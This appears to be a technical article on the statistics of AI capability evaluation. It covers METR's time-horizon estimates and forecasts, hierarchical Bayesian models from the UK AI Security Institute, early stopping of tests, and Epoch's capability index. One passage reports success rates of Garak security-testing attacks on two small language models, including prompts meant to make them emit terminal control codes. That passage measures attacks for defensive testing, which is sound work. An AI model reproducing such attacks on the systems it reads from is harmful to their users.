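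A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. Excluding the 34 of 228 tasks whose solutions are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is strong on this type of optimisation problem in general, so its high scores on RE-Bench are probably real and not a result of training on the solutions.

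Task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest AI models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, refitted the curve to 200 datasets at each noise level and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is fragile, because adding as much noise as the data already contained changed the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. With a shared slope, the adjustment was only 6% and gave a similar horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes.

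*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's noise correction lowers them. An error shared by all the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally does not change the growth rate.

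A Laplace approximation would add little to this for an AI model in the middle of the suite. The larger errors in the 501-parameter test were a standard deviation 10% too small and a peak off by 0.2 standard deviations, and these are a cautious guess for a fit with two parameters. An interval of a factor of two either way corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.35 in log h. The shifted peak would then move the horizon by 7%, and the smaller standard deviation would shrink the factor of two to 1.87. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 7% is about 11 days of progress, while the 35% from the shape of the curve is more than two months.

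Treating repeated attempts as independent would cause a much larger error, because it would shrink a factor of two to about 1.3. The symmetric shape of the Laplace interval also causes a serious error when a model's time horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. For Opus 4.6, it puts the upper end at 27 hours instead of 66. A better approximation would make the upper end more accurate, but only adding longer tasks to the suite can lower it.

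## Forecasts from a joint model of METR's data

METR fits each AI model separately and then draws a trend line through the resulting horizons. A Bayesian analysis can estimate the tasks, the AI models and the trend together, so that uncertainty about any of them carries over into the forecast. Jonas Moss did this in a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using the Time Horizon 1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025.

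### The joint model

Moss uses a two-parameter item response model. For AI model j and task i,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))),

bᵢ = c + k log tᵢ + εᵢ,

θⱼ = g(dⱼ) + uⱼ.

The first line is the usual IRT curve. Each task has its own discrimination, aᵢ, whereas METR gives each AI model its own slope. In the second line, difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of human time, tᵢ, plus a random part, εᵢ, with standard deviation σ. In the third line, ability is a smooth function g of the release date, dⱼ, plus a random part for each AI model, since models released on the same day can differ in ability.

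We can use the straight line to convert difficulty back into time. A task with random part ε is as hard as an average task that is exp(ε/k) times as long. Moss estimates that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 4.7, so a ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI model as an average 47-minute task.

*BRIDGE* (2026) applied a two-parameter model to several benchmarks and also found that difficulty rises linearly with log human time. Moss saw little curvature in METR's data, but Nguyen and Fithian found a plateau between two and 30 minutes.

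The joint model has 228 difficulties, 228 discriminations and an ability for each AI model, which is nearly as many unknowns as in the 501-parameter test. Moss fitted it in Stan with four chains of 1,000 kept draws each. AI coding assistants chose the priors, and he did not test how much the results depend on those priors.

In Moss's model, if ability grows linearly, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's bootstrap also gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months (107 to 161 days). Moss's interval is slightly narrower, perhaps because his equations have no term for families of similar tasks. The starting date affects the estimate more than the choice between these two methods. METR's doubling time since 2024 is 2.9 months (89 days), which is below both intervals.

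### Four curves with the same fit

Moss tried four shapes for g. Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially, a power law can make it grow either faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve levels off.

All four fit equally well. Their average squared errors (Brier scores) were the same to two significant figures, and their leave-one-out scores differed by at most about six points. The leave-one-out score adds up the log probability that the model gives each result when fitted without it. Six points spread over more than 3,000 pairs of AI model and task is about 0.002 per pair.

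The leave-one-out score is also a weak test of the growth curve, because if an analyst removes one result, the same AI model's results on the other tasks still determine its ability, whichever curve the analyst uses. Leaving out all the results of the newest AI models would be a harder test, but it would include very few models.

The curves diverge beyond the range of the data. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with its 95% interval.

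| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

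Moss took the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast whose milestones include an "Automated Coder" that fully automates coding. Judging by the dates, a month in the table means about 720 hours of human work. If it meant a working month of 160 hours, the linear trend would imply a horizon of about 50 minutes in December 2025, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was over five hours. The linear curve would reach a horizon of one working month about nine months before the table's one-month date.

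### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. The two are equal at 50%, because hard tasks lower the average success rate by as much as easy tasks raise it.

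At 80% they differ. Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of four hours and every task has a discrimination of 1.7 per unit of log time, which is close to what Moss's dates imply. Its typical 80% horizon is 106 minutes. But tasks that take people 106 minutes vary:

| Difficulty of a 106-minute task | Equivalent average task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier | 23 minutes | 98% |
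| Average | 106 minutes | 80% |
| One standard deviation harder | 8.3 hours | 22% |

The easier task adds 18 percentage points and the harder one takes away 58. To find the chance of success on a random task, we have to average over all difficulties:

P(success | t) = ∫ P(success | b) p(b | t) db,

where p(b | t) is the normal distribution of difficulty for tasks of length t. For 106-minute tasks the integral is 67%, so the marginal horizon must be shorter. Solving for the length at which the integral equals 80% gives 50 minutes.

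Moss found a far larger gap, but his marginal horizons are probably too short. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his typical horizon was 21.1 minutes and his marginal horizon 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. His own estimate of how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length seems too small to produce this. By that estimate, a task harder than 80% of tasks of its length is 0.84 standard deviations above average, or as hard as an average task 3.7 times as long. If all tasks had the same discrimination, the two horizons could differ by at most that factor. Variation in discrimination could widen the gap, but by a rough calculation, a factor of 26 would require more than a third of the tasks to have success rates near 50% for strong and weak AI models alike.

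### Replies from METR

Moss first described METR's published 80% horizons as typical and argued that they overstated current capability roughly tenfold. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, including unusually hard tasks, and never computes an average difficulty. Moss accepted that METR's horizons are not typical horizons, but he doubted that a method can give marginal horizons without integrating over difficulty.

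According to Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, the integral is needed only in a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. METR's simpler curve accounts for variation in difficulty with a shallower slope, which lowers the 80% horizon.

Kwa compared the figures for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon about five. Kwa expected the true marginal horizon to lie between METR's figure and Moss's typical one. Noise in the human times flattens METR's curve, so removing the noise should raise the 80% horizon. Ignoring the real differences in difficulty should raise it further, to the typical value. The 50 minutes in the example above fits this order.

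Barry had built his own Bayesian version of the time-horizon model. He also used the marginal definition, but his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. His 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, though most of the differences were within the uncertainty. Doubling METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would raise it from 42 to 84 minutes. A developer that had promised extra safeguards once the 80% horizon passed one hour would then have to add them under Barry's model but not under METR's.

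Barry attributed his disagreement with Moss to the tasks whose human time is only an expert's estimate, about 29% of the suite. He had heard that for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. Moss used a single σ for all tasks, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. Barry treated the two kinds of task separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times.

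The effect could be large. If 60% of estimates are within a factor of three, their errors have a standard deviation of about a factor of 3.7. Subtracting that variance from Moss's spread of 4.7 would leave a factor of only 2.3 for real differences in difficulty among these tasks.

Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as known. He suggested treating each true time as another unknown in the model. Tomas Korenblit, a data-science student, later did this with METR's records of individual attempts. The errors had heavy tails, and a Student-t distribution fitted them much better than the log-normal or the Weibull distribution that Moss had proposed.

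Random errors in the human times widen the intervals, but a systematic error could change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, though the public data don't show whether it did. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the horizon has grown faster than METR estimated.

### What a Laplace fit would do to the difficulty spread

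The Laplace approximation would have trouble estimating σ, even before any forecasting. In the equations above, the posterior density becomes infinite as σ and all the ε's shrink to zero together, because it multiplies 228 increasingly narrow bell curves, each evaluated at its peak. The joint posterior therefore peaks at a model in which all tasks of the same length are equally hard, which the data contradict. Rewriting each ε as σ times a standard normal variable causes the opposite problem, moving the peak towards a large σ that only the prior limits.

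A better approach is to integrate over the difficulties before estimating σ, as Nguyen and Fithian do numerically in their model. They use maximum likelihood, which gives a single estimate of σ, and marginal horizons computed from that estimate alone leave out the uncertainty in σ. In the four-hour example, the marginal 80% horizon is 62 minutes if one standard deviation of difficulty is a factor of 3.5, and 40 minutes if it is a factor of 6.4. The typical horizon is 106 minutes in both cases.

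Each MCMC draw has its own σ. The analyst solves the integral for each draw, so the resulting range of horizons includes the uncertainty in σ. Draws from a Laplace approximation to σ would work the same way, provided the analyst had first integrated over the difficulties.

### Why crossing dates are skewed

If the horizon must double N more times to reach a threshold and doubles r times a year, it gets there in N/r years. Moss's interval for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, is asymmetric around 4.3, but the corresponding interval for the growth rate is almost symmetric, at 2.79 doublings a year plus or minus 0.45. Eighteen doublings, about the number needed to reach a horizon of 125 years, take 6.5 years at the central rate, 5.6 at the fast end and 7.7 at the slow end. Roughly equal errors in the rate therefore bring the crossing date forward by 0.9 years or delay it by 1.2.

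The skew is much stronger when growth accelerates. Suppose the number of doublings after t years is 2.8t + qt², and the acceleration term q has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3. The central estimate for reaching 18 doublings is 3.6 years. Converting both ends of the 95% interval for q into dates gives a range of 2.9 to 6.3 years. The delta method's linear approximation gives 2.5 to 4.7 years, so its latest plausible date is more than a year and a half too early.

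About 1% of this Gaussian also lies below q = −0.11, where growth stops before the eighteenth doubling, so there is no crossing date. Moss says that every curve except the saturating one eventually crosses any threshold, which suggests that he restricted the quadratic term to positive values. A Gaussian fitted without that restriction would put some probability on impossible values.

The dates from Moss's quadratic curve are skewed in the same way. The interval for the 125-year horizon starts 17 months before the mean and ends 27 months after it. A symmetric interval of the same width around the mean would run from February 2028 to October 2031, five months too early at both ends. As with the 80% horizon, computing a date for each draw removes most of this error, even with Laplace draws. MCMC also captures any skew in the parameters.

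### Choosing a curve

A five-month error is small compared with the difference between the curves. The mean date for the 125-year horizon is 31 months earlier on the quadratic curve than on the linear one. A government that wanted rules in place before the chance of reaching that horizon rose to 2.5% would have until June 2031 on the linear curve and July 2028 on the quadratic. MCMC gives the correct tail for each curve, but it cannot determine which curve to use when both fit the data equally well.

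An analyst can average the curves, but the forecast then depends heavily on the weights. Jacob Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to put much more than 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. The probability of a 125-year horizon before June 2031 is about 7% with 5% weight on the quadratic curve and the rest on the linear one, and about 46% with equal weights. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes similar sensitivity in the AI Futures Model, where one parameter for faster-than-exponential growth could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

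A sampler can also return a smooth distribution that contains almost no information from the data. Moss tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date, and the posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior.

Older data might help show which curve fits best. Kwa noted that METR's measurements go back to 2019 and guessed that a linear curve or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older AI models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a bend that no single smooth curve matched. Korenblit fitted two straight lines and found the break in early 2024, after which ability grew almost eight times as fast. The usual method for weighting competing statistical models gave the two-line version a weight of 64%, though he says it and the single line fit almost equally well.

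All these forecasts also assume that difficulty keeps rising linearly with log human time. The longest task in METR's data takes 30 hours, and 125 years is thousands of times longer. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could become unusually flat or steep for longer tasks, which no fit to the present tasks could detect.

Results from new AI models can rule out some curves. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI models and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. They presented this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. METR objects to such fits because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

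An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its value at the turning point. At the time, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the ceiling was at most about 4.6 hours. Adjusting for the later change of task suite would raise it to about seven hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now estimates at 12 hours.

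## The UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built general software for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) starts from how the results are grouped. Repeated attempts belong to a question, questions to a benchmark, and benchmarks to a domain such as coding or reasoning.

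### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model treats the groups at each level as draws from a shared distribution. The simplest HiBayES example has a pass rate pⱼ for each domain j, with nⱼ questions:

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ),

log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = ηⱼ,

ηⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here μ is the average across domains in log-odds, and τ is the spread between domains. Suppose a domain's own results give an estimate y with standard error s. For given values of μ and τ, the hierarchical estimate is approximately

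(y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

A domain with few questions has a large s, so its estimate moves towards the average. If τ is large, each domain keeps nearly its own estimate, and if τ is close to zero, all domains get nearly the same one. The hierarchical model estimates τ from the data together with the other parameters. To compare several AI models, Luettgau and colleagues add levels in the same way. Each AI model's effect is an overall mean plus a random part, each domain effect is the AI model's effect plus another random part, and so on down to the benchmarks.

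They fit these models with NUTS, using four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and 2,000 to 4,000 kept draws. They look for zero divergences, an R-hat close to 1.00 and an effective sample size at least as large as the number of draws per chain. This last threshold is several times the minimum of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

### What changed in three examples

In the first example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions once each. The hierarchical model gave a pass rate of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The textbook formula gives nearly the same 95% intervals. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional error bars as much narrower than the hierarchical intervals, but those bars show one standard error, while the hierarchical intervals cover 95%.

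The overall score did change. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model weights the domains equally and puts the overall score midway between 47% and 84%. If a developer had set a limit of 70%, only the simple average would exceed it.

The interval around this overall score depends on τ, the spread between domains. Two domains provide little information about τ, so its prior matters. The two domains differ by about 1.8 in log-odds, which puts each about 0.9 from their midpoint. But Luettgau and colleagues give τ a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which by a rough calculation holds τ to about 0.35.

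The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. Both ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model favoured GPT-4o on DS-1000 (data-science code) and BoolQ (yes/no reading questions). The hierarchical model's intervals on DS-1000 were 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ they were 75% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% to 83% for GPT-4o.

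Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule that two AI models perform equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe with small tests. If one model passes 8 of 10 tasks and another passes 600 of 1,000, the intervals are roughly 48% to 94% and 57% to 63%, so the models count as equivalent under the rule. Yet under a flat prior, the probability that the first model's pass rate is over ten percentage points higher is more than two-thirds. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that a new model is no more capable than one already cleared for release.

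In the third example, four AI systems made 11,650 attempts at the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of AI agents. Most tasks had either all passes or all failures, as in METR's data. Luettgau and colleagues allowed for this with a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's pass rate from Beta(φp, φ(1 − p)), where p is the rate the model predicts from the AI system, the difficulty and the reasoning effort. The results of two attempts at the same task then have a correlation of 1/(φ + 1). If φ = 1, ten attempts at a task give as much information about p as 1.8 independent ones.

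The beta-binomial model was estimated to predict new data more accurately than an otherwise identical model without the extra variation. This is the clearest case in which the more complex analysis helps, and the gain comes from the likelihood, not from MCMC. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini on tasks of every difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones.

### The funnel

A Laplace approximation to all the unknowns at once can fail badly in these models when the groups look alike. The standard example is Eight Schools, a 1981 dataset on the effect of coaching on test scores. The estimated gains range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18, so the schools might differ a lot or not at all. Each school corresponds to a domain or a family of tasks in an AI evaluation.

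The model gives school j a true effect θⱼ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. As with the difficulty spread in Moss's model, the joint density grows without limit as τ and the differences between the effects shrink to zero together. The eight normal densities contribute a factor of τ⁻⁸, so halving τ multiplies that factor by 256, while making the effects equal worsens the fit to the data by only a limited factor. An optimiser therefore ends at the smallest τ the prior allows. The slope there is not zero, so the Laplace derivation does not apply.

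The spike is tall but contains little probability. When τ is small, all eight effects must lie within about τ of μ, so the volume of plausible values shrinks in proportion to τ⁸ and cancels the growth in density. The plausible effects form a funnel when plotted against τ, wide at large τ and very narrow near zero.

For each value of τ, the table shows the joint density at the best-fitting values of μ and the effects, and the likelihood of τ after integrating over μ and the effects. Both columns are relative to their values at τ = 10, and μ has a flat prior.

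| τ | Joint density at its highest point | Likelihood after integration | Estimate for the school with a raw gain of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 39 million | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 140 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 21.0 |

The integrated likelihood favours τ = 0.1 over τ = 10 by a factor of only 2.5, so a spread of 10 points remains plausible. The joint density exaggerates this difference, making τ = 0.1 look overwhelmingly better.

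Writing each effect as μ + τzⱼ, where zⱼ is a standard normal variable, moves the joint peak to the largest τ the prior allows. This reverses the error, as it would in Moss's model. In the version Lovick and colleagues used, log τ can lie between −5 and 5, so with the same data and prior, a joint optimiser would return τ = 148 in this form of the model and τ = 0.007 in the other.

If the groups clearly differ, as the coding and reasoning scores do, there is also an ordinary peak at a reasonable τ, and an optimiser that starts nearby will find it. The danger is greatest when there are few groups and the results in each are noisy.

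### Integrating out the group effects first

The remedy is to integrate over the group effects at each value of μ and τ, as in the 500-parameter test, and then estimate μ and τ. The determinant in the Laplace formula accounts for the shrinking volume. In Eight Schools, the Laplace approximation to this integral is exact because the effects have a Gaussian posterior when μ and τ are fixed.

Lovick and colleagues describe two established ways to finish the calculation. Mixed-model software such as TMB finds the μ and τ that maximise the integrated likelihood. For Eight Schools, the integrated likelihood is highest at τ = 0, so a fit that reports only the maximum treats the effect as identical in all schools. The 95% interval for the average effect is then 7.7 ± 8.0 points, compared with 8.1 ± 10.8 at τ = 10. Using only the best τ makes the interval too narrow, even though the integration was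 exact.

Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) avoids this by keeping many values of τ. It evaluates the integrated likelihood on a grid of these values, weights each one by its posterior probability and averages the results. The posterior for τ can then have any shape, including one that peaks at zero. Lovick and colleagues put the practical limit at about five parameters on the grid. The HiBayES comparison of two AI models would fit because it has three spreads, but the GAIA model has six parameters, made up of five spreads and φ.

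The inner step is only approximate for pass/fail data. It works well when each group has many passes and many failures, and less well when each group is one question with a few attempts. Because each question has a single effect, a simple alternative in that case is to compute the integral numerically, as Nguyen and Fithian do for METR's tasks.

### MCMC in the same funnel

MCMC does not rely on finding the peak, so the spike does not distort its estimates in the same way. The funnel still makes sampling difficult, because a step size that suits the wide part is far too large for the narrow part.

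Lovick and colleagues ran NUTS on Eight Schools and on synthetic data modelled on a study of radon levels in 85 Minnesota counties, keeping 8,000 draws each time. The lowest effective sample size for any parameter was 16 on Eight Schools and 4 on the synthetic data. With 16 independent draws, the sampling error in a posterior mean is a quarter of the posterior's standard deviation, and with 4 it is half.

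They then sampled the standard normal zⱼ in place of the effects. This non-centred form describes the same model, but the zⱼ do not have to shrink as τ does. The lowest effective sample sizes rose to 1,149 and 3,367. The runs took 44 and 62 seconds, compared with 3 and 4 seconds when the effects were integrated out first. The non-centred form therefore makes MCMC work, although it sends a joint Laplace fit to the wrong end of the scale. Luettgau and colleagues use it for most of their group effects.

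### Deciding when to stop a test

The Institute has also built a hierarchical model into the testing process. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a program that refits the model as results arrive and ends the test once the uncertainty interval is narrow enough. The interval is 97% by default, and a typical threshold is a width of five percentage points.

Pilditch tried the rule in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The early score differed from the full score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

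For a single question with pass/fail results, optstop draws directly from a beta posterior. For a group of questions, it runs MCMC in PyMC, with four chains of 1,000 kept draws by default. The added time depends on how often it checks whether to stop. With a check every ten attempts, as in one of Pilditch's robustness tests, a test that stops after 815 attempts needs about 80 refits, which would add 40 minutes if each took 30 seconds. That delay is minor when a single agentic task uses hundreds of dollars of computing, but it could be longer than a multiple-choice test itself. A grid over μ and τ with a numerical integral for each question would probably be much faster and almost exact.

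An interval that is too narrow makes the stopping rule end the test too soon. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so an interval 10% too narrow ends the test after 81% of the attempts it needs. The evaluator would then report, for example, a width of 5 points when the correct width is 5.6. Noise in the MCMC draws has a similar effect, because the test ends the first time the width happens to fall below the threshold. By a rough calculation, this noise is about 2% of the width with an effective sample size of 3,700 and 5% with 400.

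The choice of what the interval describes has a larger effect. In simulations with 20 to 100 questions and ten attempts at each, nominal 94% intervals contained the true population pass rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect link between the model and the population rate. The indirect link alone can explain the low coverage, because the interval describes the average pass rate on the questions tested and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those questions. In the simulations, differences between questions contribute as much variance as the noise in ten attempts, so the interval is too narrow by a factor of √2, which reduces its coverage from 94% to 82%.

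Adding questions does not close this gap, because both sources of variance shrink at the same rate. To estimate the pass rate on similar questions in general, an evaluator would need about twice as many questions as the rule requires. The intervals are more reliable for estimating the score on one fixed benchmark. When Pilditch replayed the pass/fail and continuous-score tests in 15 random orders, all 90 early intervals contained the full-run score.

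For pass rates below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the threshold. This requires roughly 25 times as much data and gives rare successes more chance to appear, which matters in tests for dangerous capabilities.

MCMC was not always reliable on these data. Pilditch compared the default model with a beta-binomial alternative, the type that Luettgau and colleagues recommend for agents. When every question had a pass rate of exactly 0% or 100%, the alternative produced 73,646 divergences, compared with 8 for the default, and its effective sample size fell as low as 7. In a separate analysis of scores from 0 to 10, 7,982 of 8,000 draws diverged. Pilditch calls the estimates from that fit unreliable, though a different model with no divergences confirmed the ranking. A program that refits the model dozens of times without supervision has to check these diagnostics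 at every refit and continue testing if they fail.

### Prompts that resemble each other

HiBayES requires the analyst to say which questions belong together. The method in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) infers the groups from the text of the prompts. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, clusters similar prompts and gives each cluster one pass rate. The number of clusters is unknown.

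Llewellyn and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the number of clusters, because a Laplace approximation relies on curvature, which a whole-number parameter does not have. They draw 10,000 possible numbers of clusters from the prior and calculate the exact beta posteriors for each. They then weight each draw by how well it fits the results, as Bowyer and colleagues do when comparing two models, so this method can also become unreliable if few draws fit. For 100 prompts, their prior has a mean of 51 clusters and a standard deviation of 7, so 10,000 draws would usually include none with 25 or fewer. Without such draws, the method could not find 20 clusters even if the data favoured that number. They report that their results were stable under several other broad priors.

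They tested two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security-testing tool, with 25 attempts per prompt. Clustering reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. They also found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The largest improvement was on prompts that try to make a model output terminal control codes. The table shows the estimated success rates of these attacks, with 95% intervals.

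| How the analysis groups the prompts | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt independent | 31% (22% to 40%) | 21% (13% to 28%) |
| Clusters inferred from meaning | 26% (24% to 28%) | 24% (24% to 24%) |
| Groups labelled by people | 20% (20% to 20%) | 23% (23% to 24%) |

Mamba looks clearly more vulnerable in the first row and slightly less vulnerable in the last. The grouping changes the estimate because each cluster counts equally, no matter how many near-copies of a prompt it contains.

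The intervals became narrower after the correction, although there were 5.6 times fewer independent prompts than the analyst had assumed. Like optstop's intervals, the corrected intervals leave out the uncertainty from which kinds of prompt the benchmark includes. An interval for vulnerability to this type of attack in general should be about 2.4 times as wide as the interval before the correction.

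## Epoch's capability index, fitted by full sampling

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines whole benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whereas the UK Institute's models use answers to individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. It can compare two AI models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks. Epoch has used MCMC to fit the index since November 2026.

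### Capability, difficulty, slope and noise

For AI model m and benchmark b, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. An AI model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

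Actual scores scatter around μ according to a beta distribution:

score ~ Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ)), with κ = (1 − 4σᵦ²)/(4σᵦ²).

The standard deviation of this distribution is 2σᵦ√(μ(1 − μ)). It equals the benchmark's noise level, σᵦ, when the expected score is 50%, and shrinks towards zero as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. With σᵦ = 0.1, a typical value under the prior, κ is 24. The standard deviation is then 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 4.4 at 95%. Scores on a test with 25 independent questions would have the same standard deviation. Most benchmarks have many more questions, so this noise mainly reflects differences in test set-up and AI models being better at some things than a single capability number predicts.

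Capability and difficulty have flat priors from −50 to 50 on a raw scale. The slopes share a log-normal prior, and the model estimates its spread, τ, from the data. The noise levels share another log-normal prior, with an estimated median and spread. Estimating these prior parameters makes the ECI a hierarchical model.

The zero point is arbitrary, as on any IRT scale. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of one. It then converts every MCMC draw to the ECI scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The published score is the mean of the draws, and the 90% interval runs from their 5th to 95th percentile.

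### Earlier error bars

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the logistic curve behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They fitted the curve in a few seconds by minimising the squared errors plus a small penalty on large parameter values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language questions, a slope of one and a difficulty of zero.

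Each error bar shows how far one AI model's capability can move before the loss rises by 5%. This is described as a sensitivity analysis, and the bars have no stated probability. If the errors are Gaussian and the other parameters stay fixed, a 5% rise corresponds to about seven standard deviations, while a 90% interval would need a rise of only 0.25%. Holding the other parameters fixed makes the bars narrower, because it leaves out those parameters' uncertainty. The bars also depend on dataset size. With twice as many scores, the total loss roughly doubles, so an AI model's bar gets about 40% wider even if all the new scores belong to other models.

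Epoch later moved to the bootstrap, and its analysis of 1 September 2026 used 500 bootstrap samples. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced the Bayesian model on 4 November 2026 in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. They say it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets them compare AI models directly. Barry is the statistician who wrote METR's March note, and he now leads Epoch's work on the index. He already had a Bayesian version by late August, when *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) was written. That paper credits his version and its beta noise, and extends it to four skills.

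### Strong correlations and the mass matrix

The latest published counts are 242 AI models and 41 benchmarks, which would give the statistical model about 370 unknowns. Many of these are strongly correlated. If the capabilities of all the leading AI models and the difficulties of all the hardest benchmarks rose by the same amount, the leading models' expected scores on those benchmarks would not change. Their expected scores on easier benchmarks would rise only slightly, because they are already close to 100%. The data therefore determine the position of the whole group much less precisely than the differences within it.

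Such correlations slow down Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The mass matrix, M, sets how heavy its simulated particle is in each direction. The sampler draws a random momentum p from a Gaussian with covariance M, and the particle moves with velocity M⁻¹p. Sampling works best when M⁻¹ is close to the posterior's covariance matrix, because the particle then moves farther in directions where the posterior is wider.

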